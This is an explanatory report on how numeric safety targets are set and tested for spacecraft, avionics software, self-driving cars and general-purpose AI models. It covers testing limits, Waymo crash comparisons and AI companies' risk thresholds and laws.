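Uncrewed test flights can reveal some faults, but NASA doesn't require the landers on those flights to carry life support or airlocks. SpaceX's lander can also fly without the elevator that astronauts will need to get back to their cabin, 115 feet (35 metres) above the ground. If something goes badly wrong on a later mission, NASA will have no way to rescue the crew, according to NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks*.

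### Comparing designs and disclosing risk

Risk estimates can still help engineers choose between designs. In 2005 NASA compared several ways of returning to the Moon. Launching everything on one rocket gave the lowest risk of losing the mission, but it made the launch more dangerous for the crew and limited how much could land on the Moon. NASA instead chose a large rocket for cargo and a smaller one for the crew. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues describe the Shuttle's risk assessment in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* as a way to find the main contributors to risk and help managers decide how to reduce it.

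These comparisons can be right even when the absolute numbers are wrong. If the real risk of every design is five times the calculated one, the design with the lowest calculated risk is still the safest. But a hidden fault may affect only one design and make the comparison wrong. Suppose analysts calculate a risk of 1 in 200 for one lander and 1 in 150 for another, but the first has an unknown fault that kills the crew on 1 mission in 100. Its real risk is then about 1 in 67, so NASA would choose the more dangerous lander if it relied on the calculated risks.

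Publishing a figure also lets astronauts and the public see how much risk NASA is accepting on their behalf. NASA released such figures during the Shuttle programme, and before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 it put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125. Wattles (2026) reports in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward* that NASA gave no such figure for Artemis II, which launched on 1 April 2026. Honeycutt said that these numbers usually involve guesswork and that he wasn't sure what they mean in reality. He would say only that the chance of the mission not going as planned was probably higher than 1 in 50 but lower than 1 in 2. That includes many problems a crew would survive, so it isn't an estimate of the risk to their lives.

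His caution is understandable. Orion had flown to the Moon only once, without a full life-support system, and its heat shield had come back with unexpected cracks and divots. The four astronauts joined the final review by video and heard managers discuss the heat shield, and they probably learned more from that than they would have from a single number. The public had no such access, but NASA could have published a range based on the gap between calculated and real risk on earlier rockets. If the real risk for Orion could be as much as ten times the 1 in 125 figure, the range would run from 1 in 125 to about 1 in 12.

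## Why do the numbers leave out software and design errors?

The risk calculations for early rockets left out faults that nobody knew about. In aviation, process safety and the car industry, the standards deliberately leave design errors out of the calculation. Engineers use hardware failure rates to check a design against its numerical target. For systematic failures, including all software errors, they follow required development practices instead. A system can therefore meet its target in the calculation and still have a software error that makes it fail far more often than the target allows.

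### Development practices in place of a number

The FAA defines an "error" as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. The probability limits apply only to causes that are "statistically controllable". In a simple system, a manufacturer can find errors by testing everything the system can do. The FAA accepts that this may be impossible for a complex system, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

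For complex systems, the FAA relies on development assurance, planned work to find and correct errors. The manufacturer writes the requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, the FAA recognises an industry standard called DO-178, which has five levels. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure condition, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety. Level A requires the most testing and independent checking, but no level is assigned a failure rate.

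The drafters of an early edition of DO-178 considered setting a numeric failure-probability target for software but decided against it. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes their explanation that the available methods did not give results they could trust enough. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on digital flight controls, although the agency's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes the policy as requiring a very low failure probability, then accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody can prove that the requirement has been met.

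IEC 61508 has a similar gap. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) set failure probabilities for a whole safety function, but for software each level mainly determines which development techniques the standard recommends, and how strongly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about a system's reliability.

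ISO 26262 sets a numeric limit for hardware failures but not for software errors. Suppose a car's steering hardware violates its safety goal 5 × 10^-9 times per hour, half the limit for level D. If a software error also turns the wheels once in a million hours, the steering fails about 100 times as often as the hardware limit allows, but the hardware calculation would still show that the car complies.

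### How long a test would take

Testing software as a whole, without looking inside it, can in principle measure its failure rate. If the rate is λ per hour, the probability of running for T hours without a failure is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that software with a rate of λ would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / λ

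Testing one unit to show a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour would take 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 units at once would still take about 340 years. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10^9 hours, and if programmers then changed the software, the test would have to start again.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

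Testers can try to shorten testing by fixing each bug they find and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the requirement allows about three failures in 10^15 inputs. If the program had kept improving at the same pace, programmers would have needed to fix 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

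Fixing bugs yields smaller and smaller gains in reliability because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems showing that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults makes little difference, and a faulty repair can make the software worse.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much confidence a failure-free test should give an observer who knew nothing about the software beforehand. If the software has run for T hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is T / (T + t). After 1,000 hours, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of another million. Only an observer who had strong reasons to trust the software before the test could expect more.

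Good development practice might supply those reasons, but only with a very long record of success. If a method has produced n systems and all of them met their targets, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will too at (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance that the next system falls short is still 1 in 12. Even this estimate depends on knowing that the first ten met their targets, which requires very long service for each.

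### Why several versions do not multiply reliability

Engineers make hardware more reliable by duplicating it. Software could be duplicated in a similar way, with several teams writing the same program separately and the system taking a majority vote on the results. Suppose three versions each fail once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong on the same run. If the versions fail independently, this happens on 3 × 10^-12 of runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would fail about 10^-8 times per hour. But if all three versions always failed on the same inputs, voting would not help, and the system would fail 0.0036 times per hour, more than 300,000 times as often.

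Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different programmers may make the same mistake, but Littlewood and Strigini describe another cause. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone, so versions can fail together even if their programmers share no ideas. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on its own random tenth of these and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If these failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on one input in a million. The pair actually fails together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000.

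Running several versions can still improve reliability, but engineers can't multiply the versions' failure probabilities and treat the result as established. Butler and Finelli point out that if versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failures.

### Proof, perfection and smaller claims

Engineers can sometimes prove that certain faults are absent instead of estimating how likely they are to cause a failure. To ensure that a program always finishes its work in time, Kästner (2015), in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, would choose a processor with predictable timing and prove an upper bound on the running time, rather than choose an unpredictable processor and estimate the chance of delay. This removes one kind of failure without long testing. But a proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to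 a formal description of the system, which may not match the real world. Proving that the 737 MAX's MCAS software matched its specification would not have prevented the crashes, because the specified behaviour was dangerous.

Littlewood and Strigini also suggest estimating the probability that software has no dangerous faults at all. Good development practice is evidence for this "probability of perfection" rather than for any particular failure rate. Software without such faults also doesn't become more likely to cause an accident as a fleet grows. If an assessor is justifiably 99% confident that a piece of software has none, the chance that it will ever cause an accident is at most 1%. A failure condition with a probability of 10^-9 per hour has the same 1% chance of occurring in the 10 million hours of Lloyd and Tye's imagined fleet.

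A conservative Bayesian argument combines such confidence with a record of service. Suppose the assessor is only 90% confident that the software is perfect, and it then runs for T hours without failing. If faulty software would fail at a rate λ, and x stands for e^(−λT), the chance of a failure in the next T hours is

0.1x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The assessor does not know λ, so assumes the value that gives the highest chance of failure in the next T hours. If λ were high, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were low, the software would probably survive the next T hours too. The worst value is therefore in between, and it gives a 2.6% chance of failure, compared with 50% for the observer who started with no knowledge. The weak point is the 90% figure, because Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects the evidence that could support it, such as how often a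 property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false.

A third approach is to rely less on the software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Testers can check a claim that it meets this limit, because 30,000 realistic demands without a failure give 95% confidence in it. The protection system at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand, which software alone could not provide under the guidelines. Even if the software were credited with 10^-4, separate protection would have to fail independently of the software and stop all but one in 1,000 of the accidents that the software missed.

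This is probably the soundest of the three approaches, although it works only where a second kind of protection is possible. Ladkin (2005) likewise advises engineers to stop claiming extremely low failure rates that they can't demonstrate. But requirements have become stricter. By 2011, according to Littlewood and Strigini, the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of 10^-9 per demand. Faster computers could simulate far more demands, but engineers had to consider whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was reliable.

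### Does service experience explain airliner safety?

Airliners are a difficult case for this argument because they seem to be about as reliable as the calculations predict. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models can't establish such reliability, because even a rigorous assessment may contain an error that nobody can detect. A system that must work for a billion hours has to survive far rarer combinations of events than one that must work for 10,000 hours, and its designers may never have thought to test those combinations.

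Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that airliners are safe because manufacturers and regulators investigate failures and improve the aircraft in response, and because manufacturers change their designs slowly enough that old lessons still apply to new models. Large fleets of nearly identical aircraft then fly enough hours to show how reliable they are. Reactors are too few and too varied for this, so Downer thinks regulators are wrong to treat aviation's success as a reason to trust reactor calculations.

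The FAA also appeals to experience when it defends its numbers, arguing that airliners have been acceptably safe in service. It generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, and for simple, conventional equipment it may accept engineering judgement and a good service record instead. It does not claim that a calculation would be reliable for a radically new aircraft. Downer's criticism therefore applies more to the public image of certification than to the FAA's guidance.

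Concorde is a small test of the two explanations. It was held to the numerical standard that the FAA's values come from, but its design was radical and only a few flew. Its one fatal crash, in 2000, left it with a much worse record per flight than ordinary airliners. This fits Downer's account, but it is only one accident. Calculations may still have helped engineers find weak points, even where the final number meant little.

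If Downer is right, safety can also decline while the calculated numbers stay the same. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he discusses a Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a section of its fuselage in flight in January 2024, apparently because bolts were missing. He sees the accident as a sign that Boeing's engineering culture had weakened.

### Errors in learned models

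A learned model, such as the neural network behind a chatbot, gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Its errors are systematic in origin because they come from the data and training, not from wear, but they can still look random. Butler and Finelli explain that ordinary software produces errors at unpredictable times because its inputs arrive unpredictably. The same is true of a learned model. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same question may produce an error one time and not the next. Training fixes the probability of that error, which is the same in every copy of the model.

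If an AI system makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen questions, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for questions of that kind. The rate may be quite different for users who ask other kinds of questions, and an attacker can search for questions that cause errors. Using a second copy of the system as a check gives little protection, because both copies have the same weaknesses. A different model trained on similar data may help more, but it will probably get some of the same questions wrong.

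The alternatives to a measured rate are also harder to apply to general-purpose AI models. Development assurance depends on written requirements that engineers can check the design against, and nobody has written requirements for most of what these models do. Evidence from long service is little help when developers replace their models within months.

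## How have targets been set for self-driving vehicles?

Self-driving cars use learned models to recognise their surroundings, so they can make the kind of systematic error that most safety calculations leave out. But a regulator can count the miles they drive and compare their accidents with the long record for human drivers, so it can at least attempt the derivation used in aviation.

A target for a self-driving car also has to cover more than an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) does. ASILs deal with faults in the car's electronics and software, but a car with no faults can still pull out in front of a lorry. The targets therefore limit deaths or crashes from the whole task of driving.

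### Three ways to set the standard

The strictest number comes from Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Its researchers Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the risk of a fatality at 10^-6 per hour of human driving. They assumed that society would accept machines as drivers only if they were 1,000 times safer:

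10^-6 / 1,000 = 10^-9 deaths per hour

Mobileye's researchers explain their choice of 10^-9 only in a footnote, where they mention aviation standards and the fatality rate of air bags, and give 10^-9 as the probability that a wing will fall off an aircraft in mid-air. However, aviation uses 10^-9 as the limit for a single failure condition, while the researchers applied it to all deaths from driving.

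In a footnote to *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission suggests a number 100 times looser, 10^-7 fatalities per hour of operation, as an indicative criterion for bringing fully automated vehicles to market. The Commission bases this on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, but doesn't show the calculation. The binding requirement is that the vehicle must not be more dangerous than a manually driven one in comparable services and situations, which resembles the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as good as the old one. Manufacturers choose their own criteria and have to justify them.

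Commission researchers Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) describe the 10^-7 as only an example in *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval*. They would compare a robotaxi with taxis, and an automated parking system with people parking their cars. An average for all road vehicles is probably far too lenient for a system that only moves cars slowly around a car park.

Britain has set its standard in words. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Department for Transport published a draft of these principles in *Automated Vehicles* (June 2026). Some people had asked for a numeric target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department decided against one because British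 trials will be too small for some time to show whether vehicles meet it, and collision records are unreliable in some areas. Collision figures would also arrive too late to help decide whether a new vehicle may go on the road.

The draft instead lists behaviours that an examiner can test, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The department expects vehicles that behave this way to be as safe overall as careful and competent drivers. That may be right, but a car could pass every test and still have an error that kills someone once every 50 million miles.

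### How many test miles each number needs

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the usual formula for a test with no deaths, 95% confidence requires driving about three times the average distance between deaths, or 275 million miles.

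A year later, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the minimum test distance at 30 million miles. They assumed a human death rate about three times RAND's, since 10^-6 deaths per hour at 30 miles per hour is 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. They also required a distance of only one average interval between deaths, compared with RAND's three. A car as deadly as their human driver would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

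The table converts each rate assuming a speed of 30 miles per hour. The last column applies the converted rate to the roughly 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

| Rate | Deaths per hour | Death-free miles for 95% confidence | US deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye's human baseline | 10^-6 | 90 million | 100,000 |
| RAND's human baseline | 3.3 × 10^-7 | 275 million | 33,000 |
| EU's indicative figure | 10^-7 | 900 million | 10,000 |
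| Mobileye's target | 10^-9 | 90 billion | 100 |

Mobileye's baseline would imply about three times as many road deaths as RAND's. Measured from RAND's baseline, the thousandfold improvement is closer to 330-fold.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest driverless fleet, which added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the fleet would take four and a half years to drive the 900 million miles needed for the EU figure and 450 years to drive the 90 billion needed for Mobileye's. As with other software tests, any change to the program would restart the count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that simulation would not solve the problem, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the software may not show how people react to odd behaviour by the next.

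"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" (2017) concluded that test miles alone could never demonstrate a fatality probability of 10^-9 per hour of driving, and proposed formal rules for keeping a safe distance and giving way. A car that followed the rules would never cause an accident, although others could still crash into it. The car also needs to see correctly, so the paper proposed using separate sensing systems and testing them on about 10^5 hours of recorded driving. This reduces the testing needed by a factor of 10,000, but only if the sensing systems fail independently.

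### Which human drivers?

A target based on human driving depends on which drivers, roads and crashes are in the comparison. Waymo publishes its own crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The human estimates exclude freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

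Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. In two rows of the table, this adjustment is removed by multiplying the human rate by 0.68.

| Human baseline | Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, corrected | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% |
| All five cities, corrected | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
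| All five cities, police reports only | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Phoenix, corrected | 1.95 | 0.56 | 71% |
| Phoenix, police reports only | 1.33 | 0.56 | 58% |

A rule that a car must be no worse than human drivers could therefore set the limit anywhere from 1.33 to 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. A rate of 2 would be slightly above the corrected human rate in Phoenix and 70% below the one in San Francisco. Waymo's cars do better than every baseline in the table, but a less safe competitor could pass or fail depending on which baseline the regulator chose.

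All these baselines include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, but Britain's draft principles call for comparison with unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers. If impaired or distracted people drove 5% of the miles and caused 40% of the injury crashes (both figures are invented), everyone else would have a crash rate 37% below the average, which would lower the five-city baseline from 3.77 to about 2.4. Ciuffo and colleagues warn that the problem is worse for fatal accidents, because the people involved in them are especially unlike the average careful driver. They suggest a manufacturer could set a stricter limit to compensate.

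The age of the cars in the human baseline also matters. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a criticism that comparing Waymo's expensive vehicles with the average car mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data suggest that this explains only a little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than the latest human-driven models. These percentages imply that drivers of the latest models had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, so using new cars as the baseline would tighten the target by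 those amounts.

### What driverless fleets have shown so far

Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published one in July 2026, titled *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. It reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

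That restriction was essential because companies must report even slight contact between a self-driving car and anything else. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the researchers read the crash descriptions and judged that 78% of the incidents were too minor for a typical police report. That left 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. If the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes were minor, counting every crash would give about 5.8 per million miles, making the cars' crash rate appear 43% higher than that of human drivers.

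The next table adds 95% confidence intervals for the IIHS result and Waymo's latest data, calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. Waymo's crash counts are worked out from the reductions it publishes.

| Outcome | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% | 60% to 76% |
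| Any injury (Waymo) | 271 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271 million | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Earlier studies had similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million miles. A 2025 study of 56.7 million miles found 79% fewer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

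The intervals allow for chance but not for errors in the baseline, which may be larger. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury data show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%). The two studies don't contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different years and estimate human driving differently. But a regulator deciding whether to allow the cars in one city would get a different impression from each study.

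There is now enough data to show that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human-driven ones on the streets where they operate. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, although it is based on about three crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

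Waymo has driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated, but its cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. An Arizona news article, *Data*, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell. Another car then hit the motorcyclist, who died, and the driver of that car fled. Mobileye's rules would not count this death against the Waymo car, because it did not cause the death, but Waymo's own comparison includes crashes regardless of fault.

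If this was the fleet's only fatal crash, the fleet's true death rate could be as high as 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is higher than RAND's average for human drivers. The fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles with only one death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than that average. RAND's average includes freeways and country roads, so it may be the wrong baseline for cars on city streets.

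Waymo's results also do not apply to other companies. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other operator's mileage was available. It also warned that the current reporting system could not keep track of a large expansion.

### Is beating the average enough?

Philip Koopman, who called aviation's 10^-9 a "legacy number", also objects to judging self-driving cars by their average safety. According to Infobae, he complains that companies can publicize overall safety figures to play down unusual failures. He and others also object that a good average doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and self-driving cars would kill 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by half, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 50%. Under Britain's draft principles, the government should therefore consider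 whether a vehicle disproportionately increases the risk to any group. Waymo's figures show no such shift so far, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The objection also concerns negligence. A court does not excuse a driver who runs a red light just because they have driven safely for 20 years. If a self-driving car runs a red light and kills someone, its fleet's good record doesn't show that the company took reasonable care. A standard based on behaviour is better than a death rate for judging negligence, because an investigator can ask whether a careful and competent driver would have done the same thing.

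A pattern of failures may also call for a recall even if the fleet is safer than human drivers. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix. The EU's rules require manufacturers to report within a month any safety problem that needs a remedy, whatever the fleet's overall record.

Some object that people hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, its head, Jonathan Adkins, says that we have expected self-driving cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. Smart Cities Dive reports that he wants regulators to judge the technology by data from millions of miles instead of a single incident. Britain's transport department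 argues that a standard above careful and competent driving would delay the safety benefits. If self-driving cars could take over a tenth of American driving and halve the death rate on those miles, each year of delay would mean about 1,600 more deaths, based on RAND's death rate.

This is a strong argument against keeping a safer fleet off the road until it is perfect, but a much weaker one against recalls or liability for negligence, since a company can fix a known defect while the rest of its fleet keeps driving.

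## What risk limits exist or have been proposed for general-purpose AI?

A regulator can compare a self-driving car with people who do the same job on the same roads. A general-purpose AI system has no single job, and the harms that worry its developers most, such as a terrorist using it to make a biological weapon, have no long accident record. Companies and legislators have set limits for these systems, but the main limits in late 2026 don't include a probability of harm. Some specify an ability that a model may not have without extra safeguards. Others specify a size of disaster but not how often it may happen.

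Many of the companies' limits follow from a promise made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 companies agreed there to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. The companies could base these thresholds on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, and most chose abilities.

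### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI set one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if, for several months, it makes advances as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. Few thresholds are this specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help to an attacker is meaningful.

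Companies also differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes Meta's thresholds as tripwires that lead it to stop development or withhold the model. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly use theirs to trigger stricter security and safeguards at each level.

A capability threshold differs from a failure-probability target because the same ability can produce very different amounts of harm. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, so that one attack succeeds about every 50 years. If a new model raises each group's chance to 1 in 200, one succeeds about every ten years. If only two groups a year were trying, the same model would lead to about one success every 100 years. The model crosses the same capability threshold in both cases. *The Role of Risk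 Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats capability scores as inputs to a risk calculation, not as its result.

The thresholds also don't specify how effective the safeguards must be. Stelling and colleagues found no company that set a measurable standard, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model succeed. Google DeepMind's framework refers to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Khlaaf and West object that the company used safety cases to set its targets. They say a safety case can only show that a system meets a target already derived from a tolerable level of risk.

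### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code requires companies to set criteria for acceptable risk and to leave a safety margin, for example in case a model improves after testing or users get around its safeguards. A company may estimate a risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, but it may instead use a word such as "moderate", so it can follow the code without giving a probability.

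California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Developers must assess such risks and publish their assessments and safeguards, but the definition sets no limit on how likely the catastrophe may be. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks for severe harms and report serious incidents.

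California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because a regulator could check a numerical limit much more easily than a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, working at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Three criteria cover how a company defines its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. A company can score for describing the harm in words, for attaching a probability to a described scenario, and for giving both severity and probability as numbers. All 12 companies scored zero on the third. The table shows their scores on the other two, along with their overall scores.

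| Company | Overall score | Harm described in words | Probability attached to a scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 75% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 25% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
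| Cohere | 8% | 10% | 0% |

Even the three scores of 10% in the last column were not given for stating probabilities. Meta received its score for saying it hoped researchers would get better at quantifying risk. OpenAI and Magic received theirs for defining severe harm partly in numbers. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the company did not state what chance of this it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm".

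The overall scores deserve some caution because they measure what companies wrote rather than what they do, and the criteria come from SaferAI's own proposal for managing AI risk. SaferAI also helped G42, which came third, write its framework. However, the finding that no company gave a probability doesn't depend on fine judgements about scoring. The missing probabilities explain little of the low totals, because the two criteria that require a probability make up less than 5% of the overall score.

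Some of the frameworks changed during or after the study. The evaluation covers Anthropic's May 2025 version, but in February 2026 the company replaced it with one that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but the next version removed the figure. xAI's draft had specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, left them out. By then xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues still described the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability.

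### Proposals that include a probability

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, also at SaferAI, propose that risk tolerances eventually state both probability and severity in numbers. Until that is practical, they would describe the harm in words and set a maximum yearly probability for it. In their example, the chance that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure must not exceed 10% a year.

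Campos and colleagues don't explain how they derived the 10%, and it would be a very loose limit. A 10% chance each year means a 65% chance of at least one such attack in ten years. The wording also doesn't make clear whether the 10% is a total for all AI models. If the limit allowed each of 12 companies an independent 10% risk, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be 72%.

Stelling and colleagues give another example, a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. This limit treats a loss of $600 million and a loss of $100 billion alike, since both exceed $500 million. A company that wanted to guard against the larger loss would need a second, stricter limit for it, or a line that sets a limit for each size of loss, like the one Farmer drew for reactors.

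| Source | Harm | Highest yearly probability | Basis of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None | No derivation reported |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | None | No derivation reported |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | No derivation reported |
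| Campos and colleagues | An AI model enables damage to critical infrastructure | 10% | Illustration |
| Stelling and colleagues | More than $500 million in damage | 1% | Illustration |

All of these numbers appear to be stipulated. None comes with a calculation from an accident record or a comparison with another industry, and Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it had set its tolerance.

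Raman and colleagues apply the idea of intolerable risk more widely than the companies do, to discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They recommend adding safety margins and comparing each model with a suitable base case, to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds soon but decline to give definitive estimates of likelihood, so their work is more useful as a method for choosing limits than as a source of probabilities.

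Some experts warn that AI could cause human extinction. A limit on that risk could be taken from existing limits on individual risk, because an event that kills everyone exposes each person to a risk of death equal to the event's probability. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Applied to extinction, that figure would allow about 8,000 expected deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. It would also give no extra weight to losing everyone at once or to the loss of all later generations, so it is hard to defend as an acceptable level.

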